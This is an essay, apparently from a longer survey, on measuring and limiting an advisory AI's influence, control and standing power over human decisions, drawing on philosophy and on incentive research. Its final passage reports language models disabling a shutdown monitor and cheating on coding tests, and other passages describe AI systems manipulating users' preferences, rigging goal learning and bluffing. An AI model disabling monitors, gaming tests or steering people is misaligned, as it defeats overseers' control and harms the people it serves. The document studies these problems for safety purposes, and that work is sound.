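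In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome before the AI goes ahead. The judge could answer only yes or no, which would limit their power to shape the result. But he points out that people from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 because of changes that most people now welcome. A judge could reject a good prediction because it was unfamiliar, or approve a bad one because the AI had presented it well.

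Predictions about groups would be easier to check than predictions about one person. Suppose the guardian predicts that 80% of councils would endorse its flood advice after careful study. An auditor could choose 100 councils at random and give each a month to study the advice with independent engineers. If only 50 endorsed it, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that gap. The test would give the auditor a figure that didn't come from the guardian, although a month is a short time to reflect and the engineers would also have learned their trade in a world with the guardian.

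*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that if an AI faithfully works through how someone would decide, the decision is that person's, even if the whole process takes place inside the AI. The author accepts that people could influence the world this way even if they existed only in a superintelligence's imagination. However, an auditor can't assume the process is faithful, because the audit is supposed to establish whether it is.

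In Carlsmith's view, a person who learns what she would choose under ideal conditions still has to decide how to respond: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." A clause based on this view could let the guardian tell the council its prediction, but an actual refusal would have to outweigh a predicted yes.

### Permission to steer

Suppose a guardian arranges people's lives so that they always make the choices they would endorse on reflection. It chooses which news reaches them, whom they meet at dinner and what mood they are in before they vote. The objectionable influence is never positive, because each decision moves towards the reflective one. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* quotes a comment that describes an extreme case. If drinking some water three seconds earlier would be very slightly better for you, the AI arranges for you to drink it then. The commenter regards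 that as a total loss of human control, even if the AI shares our values.

One remedy is to ask people about the method as well as the result. Most of us might endorse a better diet but not a secret campaign to change what we eat. In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from methods that exploit flaws in people's decision-making. They think the second kind reduces people's control over their choices, even when the result is good for them. Infante and colleagues object that the "person" whose control this distinction protects again seems to be the inner rational agent, since ordinary psychology affects every real decision.

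Carlsmith discusses a test that doesn't require anyone to find such an agent. If a method of persuasion would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion, that counts against it. An auditor could ask whether the guardian could have used the same method in its report to convince the council to reject the barrier. The test isn't conclusive. People would have grown attached to a different home town if they had been born there, and most of us don't regard that attachment as the result of manipulation. The test would also miss harmful messages that work only because of their content, if there are any.

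Yudkowsky would limit how much the AI does, whatever people might endorse. One response he lists to Fred's request for the wrong box is to let Fred make his own mistake, so that he learns to choose more carefully. He also suggests that a good long-term arrangement would have a few understandable background rules instead of an AI perfecting everyone's life. These limits are sensible, but they aren't part of the formula, which would give a better score to an AI that handed Fred the diamond every time.

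### The director's reflection

In the rescue case, the director proceeds with the guardian present and would decline without it. If her reflection takes the guardian's presence as given, proceeding is worth 8 to her and she endorses it. The score for objectionable influence is then 0 − 1 = −1, so none of the influence counts as objectionable. If her reflection leaves the guardian out, proceeding is worth −2 and she would decline. The score is then 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible, although neither she nor the guardian has acted differently.

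The score also depends on how much information the reflection includes. In Fred's case, the extrapolation includes where the diamond is, which he couldn't have known. If the director's reflection likewise includes whether an accident will begin, she would proceed even without a guardian in the 90% of cases where no accident will begin, and the score falls from 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An auditor should therefore limit the reflection to what someone could have found out at the time. Otherwise, the guardian will get credit for risks that merely turned out well.

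Taking the guardian as a fact works well for mistaken beliefs. If the guardian succeeds only one time in ten and she trusts it completely, she would decline once she knew its record, so the score is 1. The score is also 1 for a team that gives up a harmless project because it wrongly expects the guardian to block it. The reflective baseline counts these misunderstandings against the guardian, but not sensible reliance on it.

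But if people take the guardian's presence as a fact when they reflect, the comparison can miss the influence of threats. A robbery victim who thinks carefully about the gun will still hand over his wallet. If a guardian threatened to let a town flood unless it elected a certain mayor, the voters might well elect that mayor on reflection, and the score would show no objectionable influence. Leaving the guardian out of the reflection would reveal the threat's influence, but it would also count against every director who reasonably relies on a rescue.

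We could separate the two by asking people which guardian they would want. The director would choose one that rescues her, but the voters would be unlikely to choose one that threatens them. People would disagree about a guardian that blocks projects, so we would need a way to combine their answers. This is why Yudkowsky looked for agreement across humanity. We would also need to specify the alternatives, because the director may prefer a guardian that rescues her to no guardian, but may prefer one that publishes better safety advice to either.

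People's answers may also depend on the world in which they reflect. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. Similarly, residents of a city that relies on the guardian might wish they had kept their engineers, while residents of a city that kept its engineers might wish for free advice. Or both groups might prefer what they are used to. Either way, we have to choose which version of the city to ask before we can consult its residents' preferences.

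Yudkowsky met this problem in his own proposal. His AI would predict what people will come to value, but its decisions would be among the main forces shaping their future. He was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite loop. He allowed the AI to repeat a calculation until the answer settled, but more than one answer can be stable. Suppose the guardian rescues a director only if it predicts that she would choose on reflection to run her experiment. If it predicts that she would, it will rescue her, so proceeding is worth 8 and the prediction is correct. If it predicts that she would decline, she can't expect a rescue, so proceeding is worth −2 and that prediction is correct too. The guardian's prediction therefore determines the reflective choice that the auditor is supposed to judge it by.

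## Power held in reserve and outcomes that would have happened anyway

Someone can determine a decision even when it would have been the same without them. None of the comparisons so far can detect this influence, because they all measure influence by the difference between the actual decision and some other one.

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969). A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will make him choose the action Black wants, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can tell in time because Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black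 wants, so Black does nothing.

Frankfurt used the case against the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action he couldn't have avoided. He thinks Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because everything would have happened the same way. For the same reason, no comparison can detect Black. If we remove him, on the day or from all of history, Jones does the same thing. Announcing the removal doesn't change this, because Jones never knew about Black and so never planned around him. Yet Frankfurt also says that what action Jones performs "is not up to him."

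Philosophers still argue about the example. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Jones keeps a flicker of choice, because he could have given the sign that would have made Black intervene. Frankfurt answers that giving such a sign isn't a decision. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that, given what it means to act, nothing can cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid performing. If she is right, Black could move Jones's hand but couldn't make him sign a treaty. That matters a great deal for judging responsibility but less for auditing outcomes, since the treaty would have a signature on it either way.

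Comparing outcomes with and without Black does detect something over many decisions. Suppose Black watches a thousand officials, 900 of whom would sign the treaty unprompted. With Black there, all thousand sign, so his measured influence is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the share of officials he has to force. The other 900 count as uninfluenced, although none of them could have refused. If public opinion shifted until all thousand wanted to sign, Black's score would fall to zero even though he still had complete control over the treaty.

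### When either cause would have been enough

Frankfurt leads up to Black with some simpler cases. Jones decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. In another, he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. In a third, he would have given in to the threat if necessary, but he acts on his original reasons. Frankfurt holds Jones responsible in every version except the one where he panics.

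Without the threat, Jones would have done the same thing in all three versions, because he had already decided to. Comparing his actions with and without the threat therefore gives it an influence of zero, even when fear alone moved him. An auditor would need to know what went on in Jones's mind to tell the panicking version from the others. Frankfurt admits that this would be very difficult to find out. He also mentions that Jones may have acted on two motives, each sufficient by itself.

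The same difficulty arises when either of two persuaders would have the same effect as both. Suppose a council approves a stadium with probability 0.2 if nobody argues for it, and with probability 0.9 if it reads a favourable report from the guardian, a newspaper or both. Both publish reports. Without the guardian's report, the probability would still be 0.9, so the guardian's influence is zero. The newspaper's influence is zero for the same reason. But with neither report, the probability would be 0.2, so the two reports together have an influence of 0.7.

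One way to divide the 0.7 is to remove the reports one at a time, in both orders, and average the results. Removing the first report changes nothing and removing the second accounts for the whole 0.7, so each report gets 0.35. This is a convention for sharing credit, and it can't show which report convinced the council, which might have read only one of them.

The auditor also has to decide which persuaders to remove together. A guardian could run two copies of itself and have both send the council the same report. Removing either copy alone would still leave the council with the report, so each would score zero. The guardian could also pass its arguments to the newspaper and then publish them itself. A rule that treats all copies of the guardian, and everyone repeating its material, as a single persuader would prevent this, but somebody would have to trace where the newspaper got its arguments.

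### Domination without interference

One school of political philosophers, the republicans, holds that Black wrongs Jones just by being ready to step in. Their name comes from the Roman republic, where a slave counted as unfree no matter how much the master allowed. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines dominating another agent's choice as having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

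Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The employer's power may not change what the worker says, but Pettit would still deny that she has freedom of speech, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. People can also be dominated without knowing it. Domination therefore differs from an existence effect, which requires people to know about the AI and decide differently.

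Pettit objects to this kind of power mainly when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and making contracts. His test is whether people are secure enough in these liberties to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes provide that security without help from the law. A guardian that could only mildly inconvenience people might pass this test, but one that could silence anybody at will would not.

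Two defenders of the rival view, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. Boccacci (2023) explains in *Domination and Freedom* that they measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her, now and in the future, weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent them. A highwayman who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either one but not both. A slave with a kind master may be free to speak her mind or to avoid a beating, but not to do both. The master might also stop being kind. On this account most slaves are unfree, but the reasons depend on facts about their masters.

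Kramer's example of the gentle giant is meant to show that having power over people isn't enough to make them unfree. The giant is born in a village and is strong and intelligent enough to subject everyone there to her will. But she hates the idea of interfering with anybody, so she moves to distant hills. The chance that she will ever restrain a villager is effectively zero, so Kramer thinks it would be odd to say that she makes the villagers unfree.

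A guardian would stay nearby rather than move to the hills, so it is more like Tania, in an example by the philosopher de Bruin that Boccacci quotes. Tania stands in front of the lift in Sue's building, blocking the button, and always gives way when Sue approaches. No law would stop her from blocking Sue if she changed her mind. If Tania would never change her mind, Sue has as much freedom by Carter and Kramer's measure as she would without Tania, but less by Pettit's.

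Boccacci accepts that Carter and Kramer have answered much of the republican complaint, but not all of it. A slave without skills might face less interference under a generous master than if she were freed into poverty, and Carter and Kramer's measure would then count her as freer in slavery. He concludes that domination can lower the value of a person's freedom even when the amount stays the same.

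Carter and Kramer's approach also has a weakness that matters more for a guardian than for a single master. Suppose each of 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance each year that a guardian will take over their decisions. If the chances are independent, about 8,000 people lose control each year, and everyone else can notice and respond. If instead the guardian takes over everyone or no one, nothing happens in nearly every year, but after a takeover nobody is left to respond. Each person's probability is the same in both cases, so a measure of individual freedom that uses only that probability gives the same result for both. The probability is also hard to establish, because a long record of restraint is consistent both with a guardian that will never interfere and with one that is waiting to do so.

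Goldwater (2020) argues in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that both sides define interference too narrowly. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner even if she never touches it. Otherwise, she could free herself by sitting still. Goldwater says the same about slave masters and about laws, which restrict even people who never break them. By this reasoning, a guardian that will block a project interferes with the team in the deterrence case before anyone tries anything. The argument is harder to apply to the gentle giant, because she has no rule that would stop the villagers from doing anything.

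### Friendly masters

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the republican view to superintelligence in 2023. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) describes his argument that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so anyone who values freedom should not want one to exist. If it consulted us before acting, we would still depend on its willingness to listen. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, but Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. It would still be able to harm us if it wanted to. He thinks we would be living as its pets, even if it treated us kindly.

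Luck replies by applying the argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would also be able to interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow God either. Anybody convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks both God and a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and he questions whether we should want to be completely free.

To support this, he describes a future in which new technologies slowly corrupt humanity. People become so attached to luxury that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one version, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates sentient life everywhere. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second version, although people in it are less free. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as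 free as we can be while leaving room for an agent that interferes only when it is right to. Parents have this sort of power over children, though Luck says he isn't treating adults as children. He also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Luck's reply to Sparrow seems to be the best one, because it doesn't depend on redefining power or on trusting that nobody will use it. It gives a reason to want a guardian that can prevent catastrophes, but not one that can also choose the mayor. A system able to find and disarm any army could probably rig an election too, so people who accept Luck's reply have to regard this extra power as a drawback of the protection.

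Republican theorists usually deal with a drawback like that by adding checks. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican view to AI, describes people as free when they have "antipower", a reciprocal power over whoever governs their lives. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that an independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. But a formal right to override a superintelligence isn't enough if people can't use it in practice. Reforming the institution around the superintelligence doesn't help much either, because its power comes from the gap between its capability and theirs.

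Even a working override would give power to whoever controlled it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the people must have the power to resist the state to be free from its domination, but that this power also lets them dominate any individual. Similarly, if a majority of voters could switch off the guardian's protection of one region, they could threaten that region with its loss.

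The two views therefore differ on a guardian that reliably stays out. On Carter and Kramer's view, such a guardian leaves people about as free as before in matters outside its charge, and perhaps freer overall if it prevents invasions. On Pettit's view, it dominates them unless they can check it, however long it stays out. Pettit contrasts his view with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's, which objects to subordination, something people have to register in some way. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a stronger party can presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power. Kolodny also holds that subordination is only possible between natural persons, so his account may not apply to an AI at all, but if it did, a restrained guardian might avoid subordinating people.

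### Changing the person instead of the AI

We can also test whether Black controls what Jones does by leaving Black as he is and changing what Jones wants. If Jones had wanted something else, he would still have done what Black wanted.

A commenter proposed a test like this in the discussion under *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. If someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever she had wanted at the start, the commenter thinks the AI is probably manipulating her. An AI that isn't manipulating her would add to her knowledge and let her choice depend on her preferences.

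Information theory gives a way to measure how closely purchases follow preferences:

information = H(purchase) − H(purchase | preference)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(purchase) is our uncertainty about what a customer buys, and H(purchase | preference) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she prefers. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome we are certain of has an entropy of 0.

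Suppose half the customers prefer blue shoes and half prefer red. If they all buy the colour they prefer, H(purchase) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains once we know the preference, so purchases carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about preferences. If everyone buys blue, the purchase is never uncertain, so it carries 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the AI talks half of the red-lovers into buying blue, three-quarters of customers buy blue. H(purchase) is then 0.81 bits, H(purchase | preference) is 0.5 bits, and the information is 0.31 bits. More than two-thirds of the information in the first case is lost, although three-quarters of customers still get the colour they prefer.

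If the AI sold every customer the colour she disliked, the score would still be 1 bit because purchases would reveal preferences perfectly, so an auditor should also count how many people got what they wanted. The preferences have to date from before the AI got involved, because otherwise it could change what people like and then sell it to them. If every customer already prefers blue, a score of 0 bits is uninformative because there is no variation in preferences for purchases to follow. The auditor then has to ask what a customer would have bought if she had preferred red, as we did with Jones.

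Another commenter objected that a shop assistant might say, "We only have blue shoes in stock. Take it or leave it." Since this could be true, the commenter asked how to separate the effects of the truth from manipulation.

Part of the answer is to count leaving the shop as an option. If everyone who prefers red would sooner go without shoes than wear blue, half the customers buy and half leave, and the score is 1 bit again. An assistant who got every customer to buy blue would still score 0. But if the red-lovers badly need shoes, they will all buy blue, and the score is 0 with an honest assistant too. In that case, the auditor has to find out who limited the stock. If the AI cleared the red shoes off the shelves, it is responsible. To establish that, the auditor again needs a baseline, in this case what would have been on the shelves without the AI. This baseline is easier to establish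 because shops keep stock records.

Good advice can also make everybody choose the same thing. If customers learn that the red shoes are about to fall apart, they all buy blue, whichever colour they prefer. Varying only their colour preferences then gives 0 bits. But someone who needed shoes for a single photograph might still want the red ones. If the AI would let her have them, the others bought blue because they wanted shoes that last. An auditor should therefore vary everything that might reasonably affect the choice.

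In the deterrence case, the guardian closes only one option. Suppose many teams each choose among four projects according to their own rankings, and each project is the favourite of a quarter of the teams. Without a guardian, their choices carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about their rankings. The guardian then announces that it will block one project, and the teams that wanted it move to their second choices, split equally among the other three. Choices now carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so they still depend heavily on what the teams want. But if the auditor asks only whether each team attempts the blocked project, the answer is always no and the score is 0 bits. A charter that permits the guardian to close certain options could accept a score of 0 for those options and require decisions to respond to what teams want everywhere else.

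This test detects Black because his presence means that Jones's action carries 0 bits of information about what Jones wants. The test can't determine who is responsible when any one of several persuaders would have been enough. If a council would approve the stadium after reading either the guardian's report or the newspaper's, whatever it had wanted before, the score is 0 bits, and the auditor still has to decide how to divide the responsibility between the guardian and the newspaper.

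Another reply in the discussion pointed out that manipulation could affect which alternatives people can imagine, and so hide itself from the test. The commenter who proposed the test answered that it was a way to think more clearly about manipulation, not a definition that would withstand any amount of optimisation. If auditors scored a guardian this way, it might put the test under that kind of pressure. A choice among ten equally popular shoe colours can carry 3.3 bits of information, while a yes-or-no vote on a war carries at most 1. The guardian could raise its total score by giving people many trivial choices while taking the vote away from them. Auditors should therefore report important decisions separately.

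To test a hidden intervener, the auditor could give it false signs of what someone is about to decide. If a test official seems about to refuse the treaty and the guardian moves to stop her, the auditor learns the guardian's policy. But a guardian as good at reading people as Black might recognise the test and do nothing.

### Influence, control and standing power

The gentle giant passes every test so far. The villagers decide as they would have without her, and their decisions follow their preferences. Detecting her power requires comparing the things she could do with one another:

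standing power = max d( P(decision | policy 1), P(decision | policy 2) )

The maximum is over all pairs of policies that the AI could adopt, including ones it never will. The council in the earlier example approves a stadium with probability 0.6 if the guardian keeps quiet, 0.9 if it argues in favour and 0.2 if it argues against. If those are the guardian's only options, its standing power over the decision is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, whatever it actually does. Pettit's concept of domination is narrower, because he doesn't count honest argument as interference, or a power that somebody else can reliably check as one the guardian holds at will.

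An auditor can therefore look for three separate things. An AI influences a choice if the choice differs from the one the person would make in the baseline. It controls an outcome if the outcome would be the same whatever the person wanted. It has standing power over a person if it could change what she decides, whether or not it does. The table uses a world without the AI, or without Black or the giant, as the baseline for influence.

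| Case | Influence on the choice | Control over the outcome | Standing power over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, when Jones happens to agree with him | None | Complete | Complete |
| A team deterred from a project | Maximum | Over that project only | At least over that project |
| A council persuaded by an honest report | Some | None, if it could still refuse | Some |
| Villagers living near the gentle giant | None | None | Complete |

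Black would comply with a non-interference clause worded in terms of influence as long as Jones agreed with him. A charter could prohibit Black's arrangement with a separate rule against any policy outside the guardian's charge that secures the same outcome whatever people want. Auditors who could read the guardian's policy could check compliance with this rule without waiting for someone to disagree with the guardian.

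A rule about conduct can't remove power held in reserve, because a guardian AI that already behaves perfectly still has that power. The only remedies are to make the guardian less capable or to give people an effective check on it. The builders could limit its robots and sensors, or require human officials to approve each intervention. But a guardian with fewer robots might not be able to stop an army, and an official with a veto could use it to protect her own government's weapons programme.

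## An AI that foresees its influence but does not aim at it

Builders who can't remove a guardian's power over people's decisions could still try to ensure that it never has a reason to use that power. Armstrong considers this approach in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, Petrov saw early warning satellites report five nuclear missiles flying towards the Soviet Union, and he disobeyed orders by keeping the report from his superiors. If he had passed it on, they could easily have started a nuclear war.

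Armstrong then imagines that Petrov had porridge that morning and would have decided differently after eggs. Merely knowing this does not make Petrov less free. But if somebody served the porridge to settle his decision, that looks like manipulation. Suppose Petrov has an AI butler that can predict the effect of each breakfast. It has to serve him something or let him go hungry, and hunger would affect his decision too. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to keep the AI ignorant. He proposes "a form of indifference", in which the AI knows how its actions affect people's decisions but ignores those effects when it chooses.

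Comparing decisions can't show whether an AI is indifferent. Suppose Petrov keeps quiet with probability 0.9 after porridge and 0.1 after eggs. One butler serves porridge because it is quicker to cook, and another because it wants Petrov to keep quiet. Against a baseline of eggs, both have an influence of 0.8. An auditor could tell them apart by giving each butler a false prediction that porridge would make Petrov report the missiles, because only the second butler would then change the menu.

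Indifference also leads to a different conclusion about the voter who backs Alice after an AI serves him apricots. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, an AI perceptive enough to foresee this effect had to count the election as part of its impact. An indifferent AI could foresee the effect and serve the apricots anyway, as long as the election wasn't its reason for serving them.

### Foresight without intention

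The indifferent butler would not count as manipulative under some accounts of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses one on which influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect but the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. A butler that serves Petrov porridge for speed gives him no reasons, but it isn't aiming at his decision, so it doesn't manipulate him. This account criticizes indifference to giving people reasons, which is different from the indifference to their decisions that Armstrong recommends.

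The law might be stricter. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI's intention from what its designers wanted. Alternatively, they could ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Harm caused by the indifferent butler would meet that test, because the butler foresees everything. One commenter on Armstrong's essay compared the butler's behavior to giving a child something that looks like a water gun but fires a chemical round. The child pulls the trigger freely, but the person who supplied the gun is responsible for any deaths.

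If the butler knows that eggs will probably lead to a nuclear war and serves them because Petrov likes them, it does something terrible without manipulating anyone. Another commenter thought an AI with good values should deliberately serve the porridge. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clear exception, though he still values some degree of non-manipulation. A guardian's charter could allow for that exception by requiring the guardian to be indifferent to trade talks but not to whether an officer starts a war. But the exception could grow very large, because many decisions by a nuclear power slightly change the risk of war.

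A third commenter suggested that the butler may take its influence into account if it also tells Petrov what it knows about how breakfast affects him. If he doesn't want porridge to affect his judgement, he can then try to resist. The commenter accepts that an AI can explain only so much to people far less intelligent than itself. The warning would also influence Petrov, and the butler can foresee that too. If the warning would make him distrust himself and pass the report on, neither warning him nor keeping quiet is neutral. Still, Petrov can question a warning, whereas the porridge would affect him without his noticing. For a guardian, such disclosure seems practical for a few important decisions but not for millions of small ones.

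### Removing a path from the calculation

Researchers have expressed indifference as a formula, starting from a definition of what an AI has a reason to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition using diagrams like those for causal games. An AI can have a control incentive on something only if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the AI's reward. For example, a lecturer who wants good test results may have an incentive to control attendance when she decides whether to put a lecture online. She has no such incentive for student illness, because her decision doesn't affect it. A recommender rewarded for clicks can have a control incentive on users' opinions, because the posts it shows change opinions and opinions affect clicks.

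Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove such a chain from the AI's calculations. They apply this to what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let Z(a) be what the delicate state would become if the AI took action a. An ordinary AI maximises U(a, Z(a)), where U is its expected total reward. A path-specific objective replaces this with

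score(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The AI still counts what its action does to the rest of the world, but it assumes that the delicate state will be whatever it would have been under the default. In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows into the later delicate state from the AI's actions and from everything those actions might change.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an AI whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it. Pushing him into a river earns no reward directly but clears the path, so an ordinary AI pushes him in and takes the short way.

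With the path-specific objective, the AI scores its actions as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing him then gains nothing, so it goes the long way and gets 1. If it knocks him into the river by accident, it will take the short way afterwards, because it can still respond to where he is.

This doesn't make the AI care about the person. Suppose a coin worth 2 lies just behind him, and the AI can reach it only by pushing him into the river. The AI would push him, because the coin still adds 2 when its calculation assumes he stays on the path.

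The butler example shows how serious such side effects could be. Suppose the butler earns 3 for serving eggs and 2 for porridge, because Petrov prefers eggs, plus 100 if he keeps quiet about the missiles. He keeps quiet with probability 0.9 after porridge and 0.1 after eggs. An ordinary butler scores porridge at 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 and eggs at 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 13, so it serves porridge. If Petrov's decision counts as delicate and porridge is the default, the butler scores both meals as if he will keep quiet with probability 0.9. Eggs then score 93 and porridge 92, so it serves eggs, even though it can predict that he will probably report the missiles.

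The butler would serve eggs whichever breakfast was the default, but sometimes the default determines the choice. Suppose a guardian can prepare either a course for a city's engineers, worth 5 if the city still has engineers and 0 otherwise, or an inspection service, worth 4 either way. If the default is to give no advice, the guardian assumes the city will keep its engineers and prepares the course. If the default is to answer every question, it assumes the department will close and prepares the inspection service. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to take the default from a trustworthy policy, but somebody still has to choose that policy, as with any default-policy baseline.

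### What the objective achieves

In the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a commenter describes an AI that maximises clicks by suggesting up to five posts in turn, stopping if the user doesn't click on one. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, and if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the others. Panda posts therefore bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while cat posts bring about 0.97, so an ordinary AI shows pandas. An indifferent AI calculates as if her opinion of pandas won't change, which gives only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

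Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate removed the AI's incentive to change them, which slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy. But the AI's recommendations still changed users' preferences, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, so that actions which don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but survives clumsy handling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. A guardian could be a harder test of that stability because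 it might advise everyone at once, and an accidental slant in its answers would then push everybody the same way.

Armstrong and Gorman raise a further problem with the example of a mobile game in which an AI matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, so that she loses and buys the weapon. To make the AI indifferent, its designers tell it to predict her purchases from her original opinion of the weapons. If she chooses between two equally good swords, one plain and one flashy and expensive, the AI predicts that she will buy the cheaper one, so it has no reason to show her the flashy one.

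In a second version of the example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. Watching a mace in use raises the player's opinion of it and also teaches her how to fight with one. Because these changes always happen together, the AI never observes a player who has learned to use a mace but still rates it as she did before. Its data are equally consistent with such a player buying the sword or the mace. If the AI predicts that she would buy the mace, it will push the mace as if nobody had removed the incentive.

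The researchers who proposed the method replied that removing a control incentive doesn't rule out influence as a side effect. They adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the AI could learn to act as if it were manipulating people on purpose. Similarly, a guardian's engineering reports might change both what a council knows and which design it prefers.

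Better experiments wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose a guardian repairs a bridge. The repair affects traffic, which counts towards the guardian's score, and later affects whether the council hires engineers, which doesn't. The guardian needs to know how the city would do with the repaired bridge and a council that behaved as if the bridge were still broken. Nobody can observe that combination. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify path-specific effects over one step, but generally not over several. In a simulation, researchers can calculate these effects by running the same council under both conditions. Elsewhere, they need further assumptions.

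An adviser works by influencing decisions, so making it indifferent to that influence also leaves it little to do. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can bluff to avoid an attack. An ordinary AI learned to bluff, while one with a path-specific objective learned to be honest. In the second, an AI knows a number and can gain only by influencing the other player's guess about it, and it sometimes gains more from a wrong guess than from a right one. The path-specific objective removed the path through the other player's decision, so the AI had no way to earn a reward and learned nothing.

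Sahbane and colleagues note that such an AI won't persuade, teach or coordinate with people either. In the adviser case, the guardian would not value an answer that was useful only because it changed the council's decision. Its builders could instead reward it for accuracy, as judged by independent engineers. That would give it a reason to answer well but no reason to favor any particular bridge.

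### Learning what people want without steering them

An AI that learns its goals from people has another reason to influence them, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

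In an unriggable process, the average of the goals the AI expects to learn is the same whatever it does. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition: the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not change. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, since either parent's answer reveals the same fact.

An unriggable process can still let the AI reverse what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and it normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An auditor who looked only at the probabilities would find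 no influence, although the AI had reversed its goal in every game.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI must pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it must pursue the goal that somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Similarly, a guardian could follow the instructions that a council would have given without it, and so have no reason to lobby the council.

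This again requires a default and makes correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If a city learned something important from the guardian, it couldn't use that knowledge to change the guardian's instructions.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to keep correction possible. The AI can refuse changes to its goal at no cost, but if it accepts them, it earns

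reward(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

Here Q(a, refuse) is the total reward the AI would expect under its original goal from taking action a and refusing any change, and δ is a small bonus. Accepting changes therefore always gives the AI slightly more reward than refusing them, so it has no reason to try to prevent them.

Hudson tested this by describing the new goal to three language models. They had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs with the ordinary goal and 1% with the new one. The new goal removed their reason to interfere with the monitor, but they still cheated on the tasks in 92% of runs.

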